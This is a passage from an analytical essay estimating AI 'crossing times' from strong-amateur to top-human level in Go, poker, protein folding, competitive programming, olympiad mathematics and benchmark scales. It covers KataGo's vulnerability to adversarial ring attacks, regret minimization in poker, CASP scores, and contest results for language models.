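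KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after further training, it won 47 per cent of games against the patched program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own, after more than twice as much training on such positions. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, so that KataGo met a new version of the adversary each time. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. New adversaries beat all three:

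| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91 per cent came from a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. All the other results in the table came from variants of the ring attack that human players can hardly tell apart. The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, and Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any single fixed attack took little computation. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. They suspect that self-play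 causes these weaknesses, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never see the positions that would expose its mistakes.

These defeats weaken the usual argument from Elo ratings, which predict that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. Here an amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Grace's reasoning about AlphaGo Zero and Ke Jie assumes that such loops don't occur. It is probably still sound for opponents who try to play good Go, because the loop depends on a strategy that almost nobody would use except to exploit KataGo's flaw. KataGo has been public since 2019, and many professionals had used it before the first known exploitation of the flaw.

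Whether Go programs count as superhuman therefore depends on what the opponent knows. They have been superhuman since 2017 against people who simply play their best, but even in 2024 the strongest public programs were not reliably better than people who had studied the ring attack. By the second standard, Go is an unfinished case with a crossing time of at least 13 years.

The same problem affected much weaker programs. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur 5 kyu, gave Handtalk a 20-stone handicap and won, after spending many games learning its faults. Players of about 6 dan who had played it only once before had lost after giving it 13 stones. The appropriate standard depends on whether anyone has a reason to look for such faults. Few people would bother in a friendly game of Go, but Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated financial trading could do serious damage.

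## What do poker and protein folding add?

Poker programs took about five years to go from strong amateur to top-human level at the simplest form of the game that people play competitively. For the more popular forms, nobody recorded when programs reached good amateur level. In protein folding, the end of the equivalent period is well documented, but the start isn't obvious because people don't predict the shapes of proteins unaided. Both cases are harder to interpret than chess or Go, where programs could earn a rating or a rank at each stage.

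Most poker programs play Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and all players share five more that the dealer turns face up in stages. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the last bet) or raise. In *limit* poker the rules fix the size of each bet, while in *no-limit* poker a player can bet any amount up to all their chips.

Researchers measure poker results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/g. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand. In the two-player game, someone who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that a professional aims to win at least 50 mbb/g from a weaker opponent.

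### Learning from regret

The search methods used in chess don't work for poker, because the best action with one hand depends on what the player would do with other hands. Someone who bets only with strong cards reveals them by betting, so a good player sometimes bluffs. Programs therefore aim for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In two-player poker, a program that plays its equilibrium strategy will at least break even on average against any opponent, provided the players take turns as dealer.

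Most strong poker programs look for an equilibrium with *counterfactual regret minimization*:

1. The program starts with random strategies for both players.
2. At each decision, it works out what every action would earn on average if both players otherwise kept to their current strategies.
3. It subtracts what its current mix of actions earns. The difference is its *regret* for not always choosing that action. It multiplies the regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play lead to this decision, and adds the result to a running total.
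4. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals.
5. After many rounds, it averages all the strategies it has used.

Kuhn poker shows how this works. Two players each put in one chip, take one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king, and may bet one more chip. Suppose the second player has the queen and the first player bets. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips if the first player has the jack and loses 2 if the first player has the king. In the first round the first player bets at random, so both cards are equally likely and calling earns 0 on average. Calling half the time and folding half the time loses 0.5 on average, so the regret is +0.5 for calling and −0.5 for folding. In the next round the second player always calls with the queen.

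Bluffing with the jack now loses money, so the first player learns to stop. Once the first player bets only with the king, the second player learns to fold the queen, and bluffing becomes worthwhile again. The strategies keep cycling, but their averages converge. At a typical equilibrium, the second player calls with the queen a third of the time, and a quarter of the bets made against that hand are bluffs. Calling then earns ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1, the same as folding, so the second player can't gain by calling more or less often. The first player also can't gain by changing how often they bluff with the jack, because a bluff loses 2 chips to the king and breaks even against the queen (⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2 = 0). On average it loses 1, the same as not bluffing.

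Full-sized poker is much larger. Two-player limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*), and the no-limit game has more than 10¹⁶⁰. For years, programs could solve only simplified versions that treated similar hands, or similar bets, as identical.

### How many hands does a fair test need?

Luck matters so much in poker that a short match says little about skill. If the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of *s*, the average over *n* hands has a standard error of

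standard error = s / √n

In two-player limit hold'em, *s* is about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 mbb. After 500 hands the standard error is 5,000/22.4, or about 224 mbb/g, more than four times the margin a professional hopes to win by. Detecting a lead of 50 mbb/g with 95 per cent confidence takes about 38,000 hands, enough to bring 1.96 standard errors down to 50 mbb/g.

Organisers can reduce the luck by running *duplicate* matches. Two people play separate copies of the program in different rooms, and each person gets the cards that the program gets in the other room. Averaging the two results cancels much of the luck of the deal. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, puts the standard deviation of a duplicate hand at about 1,800 mbb. At that figure, the requirement falls to about 5,000 duplicate hands, or 10,000 hands in all.

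No-limit poker needs longer matches because players can win or lose whole stacks in a single hand. For the 2017 match between the program Libratus and four professionals, the published margin and significance level imply a standard error of about 40 mbb/g after 120,000 hands, and therefore an *s* of about 14 big blinds. At that *s*, detecting a lead of 50 mbb/g would take about 300,000 hands.

### Two-player limit poker

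A research group at the University of Alberta wrote many of the leading poker programs. Its first notable program, Loki, played limit hold'em against several opponents at once. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent comparison of AI with people, dates Loki to 1997 and rates it "better than average". *AI Beats Human Poker Champions* (Johnson, 2008) reports that the group's early prototypes started to win hands in 1998. "Better than average" could describe a wide range of players, so Loki gives only a rough idea of when programs became good.

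The group's next important program, PsOpti, played two-player limit hold'em in 2002 and 2003. It did well against many people but lost to the expert Gautam Rao, who took advantage of its failure to adapt to its opponent. The best evidence of its level came more than ten years later. In January 2015 the group released Cepheus, which plays the game almost perfectly, and let anyone play against it online. Bowling and colleagues took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands each and sorted them into five equal tiers. They used half of each person's hands for the sorting and the other half to measure the tier's results, so that lucky players wouldn't look skilful. The group also had its older programs play Cepheus:

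| Player | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Online visitors, lowest fifth | 225 |
| Online visitors, middle fifth | 119 |
| Online visitors, highest fifth | 87 |
| PsOpti4 (2003) | 75 ± 24 |
| Polaris (2007) | 26 ± 3 |
| Polaris (2008) | 22 ± 3 |
| Hyperborean (2011) | 8 ± 2 |

PsOpti4 lost to Cepheus, a nearly perfect program, about as slowly as the best fifth of the visitors did. People who play hundreds of hands against such a program for no money are probably keen amateurs, so 2003 is a reasonable date for strong amateur level. This date is less certain than the dates for chess because the visitors were self-selected, and because a program that loses slowly to Cepheus can still have faults that a person could exploit.

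The end date for poker depends on two matches. In July 2007 Polaris, another Alberta program, played two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, in four duplicate sessions of about 500 hands. The humans won two sessions, Polaris won one and one was a draw. University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* puts the humans' overall lead at $395, with bets of $10 and $20. That is about 10 mbb/g, a quarter of the standard error of 40, so the match was effectively a tie.

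A year later an improved Polaris played seven members of a poker coaching site, all specialists in the two-player limit game. Many professionals considered one of them, Matt Hawrilenko, the best in the world at it. Polaris won three matches, lost two and drew one. *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* (Harris, 2008) describes a session in which Mark Newhouse won $251,500 while a teammate, IJay Palansky, lost $307,500 with the opposite cards. Over all six matches Polaris led by about 32 mbb/g, roughly one standard error, which is weak evidence that it was the better player.

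Johanson, who worked on Polaris, later reanalysed both matches with a method that removes more of the luck. The Alberta group had already developed it, and Polaris used a version during the 2008 rematch to choose between its strategies. Because the group knew how Polaris would have bet with every hand, Johanson could average its results over all the cards it might have held while making the same bets, and also correct for lucky deals. By this measure Polaris was ahead in all four 2007 sessions, by an average of about 50 mbb/g, and significantly ahead in three. In 2008 it was ahead in four of the five matches with usable records, again significantly in three.

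On that evidence, Polaris may already have been better than Laak and Eslami when it lost to them. But neither of them was the best in the world at two-player limit, so 2008 is the safer finishing date. Ho's *U of A computer wins poker competition* quotes Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta group, as saying after the rematch that Polaris was "on the level of the absolute best human players". The crossing time is therefore about five years, from 2003 to 2008.

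*AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 18 years for limit hold'em, from Loki in 1997 to Cepheus in 2015. But Loki played a different form of the game, and programs had caught up with people long before Cepheus, which reached a much higher standard. Its creators ran an improved kind of regret minimization for 68.5 days on 200 computers, until even a perfect opponent could expect to win less than 1 mbb/g from it. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands, which is too few to show reliably that Cepheus is imperfect, because the standard error would still be about 0.64 mbb/g.

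Very few games that people play have such an exact upper limit, and this one shows that Polaris was far from perfect. A perfect opponent could have won about 235 mbb/g from the 2008 version, ten times what Cepheus won. As the ring attack in Go also showed, a program can match the best human players in ordinary play and still have large weaknesses that they haven't found.

### No-limit and six-player poker

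In 2015 Claudico, from Carnegie Mellon University, lost to a team of professionals at two-player no-limit poker by 91 mbb/g over 80,000 hands. The poker press called this a huge margin, while *AI Performance on Human Tasks* calls the match a statistical tie. Both descriptions are fair. If results varied as much from hand to hand as in the Libratus match, the standard error was about 50 mbb/g and the 95 per cent margin of error about 97, slightly more than the professionals' lead. The professionals were probably better, but 80,000 hands were not quite enough to show this with 95 per cent confidence.

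DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, was the next program to play professionals. It looks a few actions ahead, then uses a neural network to estimate the value of every hand each player could have. The network learned from millions of random poker situations that other software had solved. In November and December 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries and won by an average of 492 mbb/g (thousandths of a big blind per hand).

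That margin is suspiciously large. The professionals lost 492 mbb/g, two-thirds of what they would have lost by folding every hand. Only 11 of the 33 played all 3,000 requested hands, and DeepStack beat those 11 by a smaller estimated margin of 394 mbb/g. The best of them lost by an estimated 70 mbb/g, which was too small a margin to tell which player was better. Brown and Sandholm note in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that these players didn't specialise in the two-player no-limit game. The results therefore show that DeepStack could beat many professionals, but not that it could beat the best.

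Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon, faced a harder test in January 2017. Four specialists played 120,000 hands against it over 20 days for shares of a $200,000 prize fund. It won by 147 mbb/g overall and beat each of them individually. Libratus used a strategy computed in advance for the early betting rounds and worked out a more detailed one during the later rounds of each hand. Overnight, it computed better replies to the bet sizes its opponents had used most. The specialists had time and a financial reason to look for weaknesses, so this match is better evidence of superhuman play than a short contest between strangers. On this evidence, AI became superhuman at two-player no-limit poker in 2017.

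The start of the crossing is much less certain. Claudico was probably well above strong amateur level in 2015, which makes the crossing time at least about two years. Programs of that period also had serious faults. Moravčík and colleagues report that leading entrants in the 2014 and 2016 computer championships could lose more than 3,000 mbb/g to a testing program that knew their betting probabilities, four times what they would have lost by always folding. Human opponents didn't know those probabilities, but a patient amateur might have found some of the faults.

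A much earlier start is possible too. In 1983 the poker writer Mike Caro reported that a home-made program called ORAC, which played limit and no-limit hold'em, was beating professional-level opponents in private. At the 1984 World Series of Poker it mostly lost to champions. If ORAC was as good as a strong amateur, the crossing time for no-limit was about 33 years. But hardly anyone else tested it, and Caro's account is weak support for such a long estimate.

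Six-player no-limit, the form people play most, was the last in which AI beat professionals. In 2019 Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. After a correction for luck, it won by 48 mbb/g, with a standard error of 25. That is barely significant on a one-sided test, so Pluribus had probably reached top-human level, but its lead is far less certain than Libratus's. Pluribus also had no mathematical guarantee against losses, because an equilibrium strategy no longer provides one when there are more than two players.

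No program before Pluribus left a usable record against amateurs at this game. Loki also played several opponents at once, but under limit rules. The answer for "poker" therefore depends on which form the word means:

| Meaning of "poker" | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player limit | PsOpti4, 2003 | Polaris, 2008 | 5 |
| Two-player no-limit | Claudico, 2015, or earlier | Libratus, 2017 | at least 2 |
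| Six-player no-limit | unknown | Pluribus, 2019 | unknown |
| Any form, until programs match people at one | Loki, 1997 | Polaris, 2008 | 11 |
| Any form, until programs match people at the most popular | Loki, 1997 | Pluribus, 2019 | 22 |

Only the first row has the same game and evidence of human performance at both its start and its end. Even so, the five years understate how long it took to build programs that could beat people at poker in general. After Polaris matched the best players at the simplest version, researchers needed another 11 years to do the same at the version most people play.

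### Protein folding and the CASP contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can find the shape by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein, but this may take months or years. Since the 1970s they have also used computers to try to predict the shape from the amino acid sequence.

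The main test of these predictions is CASP (the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have just found, or are about to find, but have not yet published. Independent assessors then compare teams' predictions with the experimental results. Teams cannot look up the answers, and their results don't depend on opponents or the luck of the cards, as they do in poker.

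The best-known score is the *global distance test* (GDT). A computer lays the predicted chain over the experimental one and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie close to their correct positions. It does so for four distances, 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and averages the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A prediction scores 75 out of 100 if it places 40 per cent of a protein's amino acids within 1 ångström, 70 per cent within 2, 90 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8.

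Proteins that resemble ones with known shapes are much easier to predict, so the fairest comparison over time uses only the hardest proteins, which have no such relatives. From 2006 to 2016, the best team's median score on these proteins stayed in the 30s or low 40s. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 at CASP13 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised it to 87 at CASP14 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's better-known median of about 92 covers all the proteins, including the easy ones, so comparing it with the earlier scores of about 40 exaggerates the improvement.

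AlphaFold used evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so comparing the same protein across many species gives hints about which parts are close together. The 2018 system used a neural network to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids, then searched for a shape that fit them. AlphaFold 2 used a single network to go from the sequences to the positions of the atoms, trained on the many thousands of shapes that biologists had already found by experiment.

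DeepMind did not enter CASP15 in 2022, but most of the leading teams built on AlphaFold 2. The contest's focus moved to harder problems, such as predicting how several proteins fit together. At CASP16, in 2024, the assessors found that for each individual protein unit in the test, at least one team had predicted the overall fold correctly, and they judged that part of the problem nearly solved. Predicting the structures of large assemblies and RNA molecules remained much harder.

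### Is there a human range in protein folding?

Predictions in protein folding are judged by their agreement with experiment. John Moult, a founder of CASP, has suggested that a prediction scoring about 90 is comparable to an experimental result, since two experiments on the same protein can differ by about as much. AlphaFold 2 reached this level on most of CASP's proteins in 2020. Nobody can look at a sequence of 300 amino acids and write down, unaided, where thousands of atoms will go. There has therefore never been a human beginner, strong amateur or champion to compare a program with, and there is no standard deviation of human skill.

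The nearest thing to an amateur is a player of Foldit, an online game that researchers at the University of Washington released in 2008. Players pull and twist a protein on the screen, and their score rises as the shape becomes more physically plausible. In 2010 the game's developers published a comparison between players and Rosetta, the laboratory's own prediction software, on ten proteins whose shapes were not yet public. The players did better on five, about as well on three and worse on two. The next year, players took about three weeks to model a monkey-virus protein well enough for scientists to work out its structure, which they had failed to do for over a decade.

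These results put the software of 2010 slightly below good Foldit players. Measured from 2010 to AlphaFold 2, the crossing time would be about ten years, or a little less if the software caught up with the players soon after 2010. But the players used tools taken from Rosetta and often began with shapes it had produced, so their results show how much human judgment could add to the software rather than how well humans fold proteins. The game's developers also chose puzzles small enough for people to handle.

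CASP allows a second comparison because it accepts both automatic servers and expert teams. Servers must answer within about three days, while the experts have about three weeks and can look at the servers' predictions first. By 2006 the best server did better than all but a handful of the expert teams. If that counts as a high level of human skill, programs took another 12 to 14 years to far outperform every other team, in 2018 or 2020. This comparison has the same flaw as the Foldit one, because the experts' predictions came largely from software. DeepMind also entered AlphaFold as an expert team in both years and adjusted a few of its 2020 predictions by hand, so the winning entry was not purely automatic.

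Protein folding belongs among the precedents mainly because progress was so fast at the end. After ten years of little progress on the hardest proteins, the top score more than doubled between 2016 and 2020. Go programs had a similar flat period before AlphaGo, but they could play millions of practice games against themselves. AlphaFold had to learn mostly from a limited stock of expensive experiments, on a problem that scientists had worked on for decades because they wanted the answers. It shows that rapid progress near the end is not limited to games, and it is one of the few well-measured examples from science.

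That speed still doesn't give a crossing time. Counting from a GDT score of 40 gives four years, but no group of people performs at 40, and starting at 30 or 50 would be just as defensible. The estimates of ten years from Foldit and 12 to 14 years from the expert teams are somewhat better grounded, but both compare software with people who were using software. Protein folding is more useful as evidence of how fast AI can improve at a scientific task than as another crossing time.

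## How long did language models take?

Language models took between one and three years to go from strong amateur to top-human level at competitive programming. In the leading mathematics contest for school students, they went from a silver medal to a perfect score in two years. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a huge amount of it, and people can use the same model for many tasks. Programming and mathematics contests give the clearest dates because they rank many people on new problems. Exam-style benchmarks cover more subjects, but they usually compare models with far fewer people.

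### Competitive programming

In a programming contest, people get a set of problems and a few hours to write programs that solve them. A judge runs each program on hidden test cases and rejects it if it gives a wrong answer or takes too long. Codeforces, a website that hosts frequent contests, rates its users on a scale much like Elo.

DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first program to keep up with human contestants. DeepMind tested it on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021 and estimated its rating at 1238. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) places that rating in the top 28 per cent of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. Li, Sun and colleagues, in *GrandCode* (2026), place AlphaCode only in the top 54 per cent of competitors, probably because they count a different group. AlphaCode 2 reached the 85th percentile in December 2023. Both programs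 wrote up to a million candidate solutions to each problem and submitted about ten.

General chatbots were much worse at first. They improved quickly once OpenAI began to build *reasoning models*, which learn by reinforcement learning (training that rewards success) to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI gives ratings from simulated Codeforces contests in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025):

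| Model | Date | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1-ioi | September 2024 | 2214 | 98th |
| o1 | December 2024 | 1673 | 89th |
| o3 (early version) | December 2024 | 2724 | 99.8th |

o1-ioi has a higher rating than o1 because OpenAI gave it extra training and a special search procedure for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It had the same ten hours as the human contestants, and could submit 50 solutions to each problem. It wrote thousands of programs, ran them on test inputs that it had also written, and grouped together the programs that gave the same outputs. It then submitted programs from the most promising groups.

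At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI's o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, in the 49th percentile, using a hand-designed procedure to choose 50 programs to submit for each problem. Choosing the 50 at random would have earned about 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal, so the model could already write good solutions but often failed to recognise them. o3 later scored 396 on the same problems with only 50 submissions per problem and no hand-designed procedure. During training it had learned to write a slow, simple program and use it to check the answers of a faster one.

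o1-ioi was thus in the 98th percentile on Codeforces and the 49th at the IOI. Each country sends its best young programmers to the IOI, so an average contestant there is far better than a typical Codeforces user.

By the summer of 2025, OpenAI's systems were close to the top of student contests. One beat all but five of the 330 human contestants at that year's IOI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). In September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which teams of university students compete. The models had the same problem sheets and five-hour limit as the students, and an official judge checked their answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*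 (2025). AiNews' *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals* (2025) reports that the best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11.

At the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals, OpenAI's models solved 12 problems. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last on its ninth attempt. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI confirming that its system could run code but had no internet access. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, a result that Lin and Cheng (2025) call a profound leap in abstract problem solving in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*.

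The ICPC result gives an early date for reaching the level of the top humans, because the contestants are university students, who are not always the world's best programmers. Li and colleagues report that their system, GrandCode, came first in three live Codeforces rounds in March 2026. Two of those rounds were for lower-rated users, so it faced the strongest regular competitors in only one.

The AtCoder World Tour Finals, held in Japan in July 2026, gave much better evidence. Twelve of the world's best competitive programmers took part in the algorithm division, where contestants look for efficient and exact solutions. OpenAI, which sponsored the event, entered a system in an exhibition match. The system solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved, and scored 8,300 points to the best human's 4,300. But it needed about three hours to solve one of the two hardest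 problems.

OpenAI also won the heuristic division, where contestants try to score as high as they can on an open-ended task. Its model had come second in 2025, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that for 2026 the organisers chose a problem they thought would favour humans. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score.

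Two starting levels and two finishing dates give four crossing times:

| Start | To the ICPC finals (September 2025) | To the AtCoder finals (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 85th percentile on Codeforces (AlphaCode 2, December 2023) | 1 year 9 months | 2 years 7 months |
| 98th percentile on Codeforces (o1-ioi, September 2024) | 1 year | 1 year 10 months |

The best single estimate is 2 years and 7 months. A contestant in the 85th percentile is a serious amateur, and the AtCoder finalists were specialists at the top of their field. As in chess, the last stage was slower than the one just before it. OpenAI's models went from the 98th percentile to 175th in the world in about three months, then took another 19 months to beat the best.

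These dates are for the best systems that companies could run, which were sometimes well ahead of what the public could use. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared models with the human contestants on problems from many informatics olympiads. GPT-5 placed at about the 82nd percentile, only a month after OpenAI announced its perfect score at the ICPC. The gap between company and public systems was probably smaller by July 2026. The AtCoder system combined a small program that let it use more computing power on each problem with a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released that same week.

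### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for people under 20. Contestants write proofs for six problems over two days. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42.

| Year | AI result | Points | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind, silver-medal level | 28 | experts translated the problems, and the systems took two to three days |
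| 2025 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gold-medal level | 35 | ordinary language; Google's system kept to the human time limit |
| 2026 | Huawei and RedNote, perfect score | 42 | no human help, a set time limit and grading by the organisers |

The conditions became harder as the scores rose. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives most weight to Google's 2025 result because the organisers certified it and the problems were new. OpenAI got the same score but did not officially enter (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025). Neither matched the five human contestants who scored full marks that year.

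At the 2026 maths Olympiad, seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits the Chinese social media company RedNote with the first perfect score by an AI. Huawei announced one in the same week, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The Standard also reports that an investor, Deedy Das, gave the problems to four other leading models, which all scored 42, the maximum.

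AI therefore took two years to go from silver-medal level to matching the best contestants. This period starts too late to cover the whole crossing time, because a silver medallist at the IMO is already much better than a strong amateur. The end point is uncertain because nobody can score more than 42, so we can't tell from a perfect score whether an AI is better than the best teenagers or has only caught up with them. The best living problem-solvers may also be former contestants who are now too old to enter.

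Results from a single year can also mislead, because the problems vary in difficulty from year to year. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 gold medal gave observers little new information. The problems Deep Think solved were easy to medium by olympiad standards, and it had already solved a harder one from the US olympiad in the spring. If the problems had been slightly harder, the same systems might have won silver again, and a gold medal in 2026 might then have looked like a sudden jump.

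Publicly available models made most of their progress in the final year. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new contest problems as soon as they appear, found that the best models it tried scored slightly under 40 per cent on the 2025 IMO, or about 16 points. If Das graded his four models correctly, publicly available AI went from below a medal to a perfect score in twelve months.

### Putting people on a benchmark scale

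Few subjects have contests like these, so researchers usually have to use benchmarks, on which language models have also improved very fast. Margondai and colleagues report that on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, PhD-level experts scored 65 per cent when the best model scored 39 per cent, and that models passed the experts within about a year. They find that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert scores to at or above them in one to two years.

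A single benchmark covers only a small range of skill. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test, and strong models all score near 100 per cent on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by estimating a capability *C* for every model and a difficulty *D* for every benchmark, on one scale. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

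The number α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The formula has the same form as the one for Elo ratings, with a benchmark in place of the opponent.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. On a benchmark with α = 2, a year of progress at that rate would raise the best score from 50 per cent to σ(2 × 0.55), or 75 per cent. The research organisation Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses different units.

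The scale says nothing about people until someone adds them to it. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected human scores on the same benchmarks and treated each group of people as if it were another model:

| Group | Estimated capability | When the best models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | after the study |
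| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

A skilled generalist, such as a PhD student answering questions outside their own field, is close to strong amateur level. The crossing time from that level to the forecast date for top performers is about three and a half years. The lab's 29-month figure uses starting and ending skill levels that are both too low.

The forecast assumes that models keep improving at a constant rate. The steps from average human to domain expert and from domain expert to top performer are each 1.99 units. If the first took 29 months and ended in May 2025, the second should also take 29 months and end in October 2027. That is the lab's central estimate, with a 95 per cent range of May 2027 to March 2028. Ho and colleagues' slower trend would reach only about 4.4 by October 2028, but the lab dropped eight benchmarks and refitted the scale, so the two sets of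 units may not match.

The positions of the human groups are the weakest part of this work. Most are based on two to four scores. The top-performer level is based on only two, both 90 per cent. The best player of GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, got one, and a three-time IMO gold medallist got the other on MATH, a collection of school competition problems. The skilled generalists' score on MATH comes from a single computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics.

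Even the labels are uncertain. The lab changed two of them in its second study without any new testing of people. It reclassified the gold medallist as a domain expert. It also moved a score of 89.8 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from domain experts to top high-school students, because the exam's creators had estimated that score from the best student results.

The lab had to leave out the eight benchmarks because they reversed the order of the human groups. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for humans but have been hard for AI, while experts had mostly taken difficult science exams. Since the scale measures difficulty by how badly models do, the average human came out above the domain expert.

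*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that any claim of "human level" depends on the benchmark and on which people took it, often students or paid online workers. The researchers would prefer to express difficulty as the share of the world's population that could answer a question. On a scale with base 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and one that one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world, so they ask a language model to estimate the world population's results from those of smaller groups. Relying on these estimates is a large assumption, but the scale at least makes the comparison with humans explicit.

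### Four kinds of skill

One number can't describe a system that is excellent at chemistry questions and poor at simple visual puzzles. The lab's second study, from late summer 2026, therefore gives each model and each group of people four abilities. The formula for a benchmark becomes

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where θ₁ to θ₄ are the abilities, a₁ to a₄ are the weights that the benchmark gives them, *d* is its difficulty and *g* is the score from guessing.

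Suppose an exam has a difficulty of 2, weights of 2 on science and 1 on puzzles, and four options per question, so that *g* is 0.25. Someone with a science ability of 2 and zero for everything else can expect 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(2), or 91 per cent. Someone with a puzzle ability of 2 and zero for everything else can expect 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(0), or 63 per cent. The formula lets a strength in one skill make up for a weakness in another. This is reasonable for a broad exam, but less so for a task that needs several skills at once.

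The four skills came out of the fit, and the lab named them after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | science exams | above every human group |
| Fluid intelligence | abstract puzzles | around skilled generalists, below experts |
| Agentic capabilities | long computer tasks | around skilled generalists |
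| Older question-answering tests | early language benchmarks | unknown, because nobody has tested them |

In science, the best model scored 94.6 per cent on the hardest GPQA questions, against 81.2 per cent for experts in the field. In the same study, every model since 2023 ranks above all the human groups on this skill. That contradicts the first study, in which models passed skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts a year later. The lab's explanation is that high scores on these exams come from recall across a wide field, and no individual can match a language model at that. If so, the science results are weak evidence of how long AI took to become good at science.

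For the other two skills, the crossing times are projections. On fluid intelligence, the lab expects models to match the domain expert in spring 2027 and the top performer in mid-2028, roughly two years after the skilled generalist. On agentic work, where a model carries out a long task instead of answering a question, it expects them to pass a committee of domain experts by mid-2027, only a year after the skilled generalist. The 95 per cent ranges extend several years later, and much later for agentic work.

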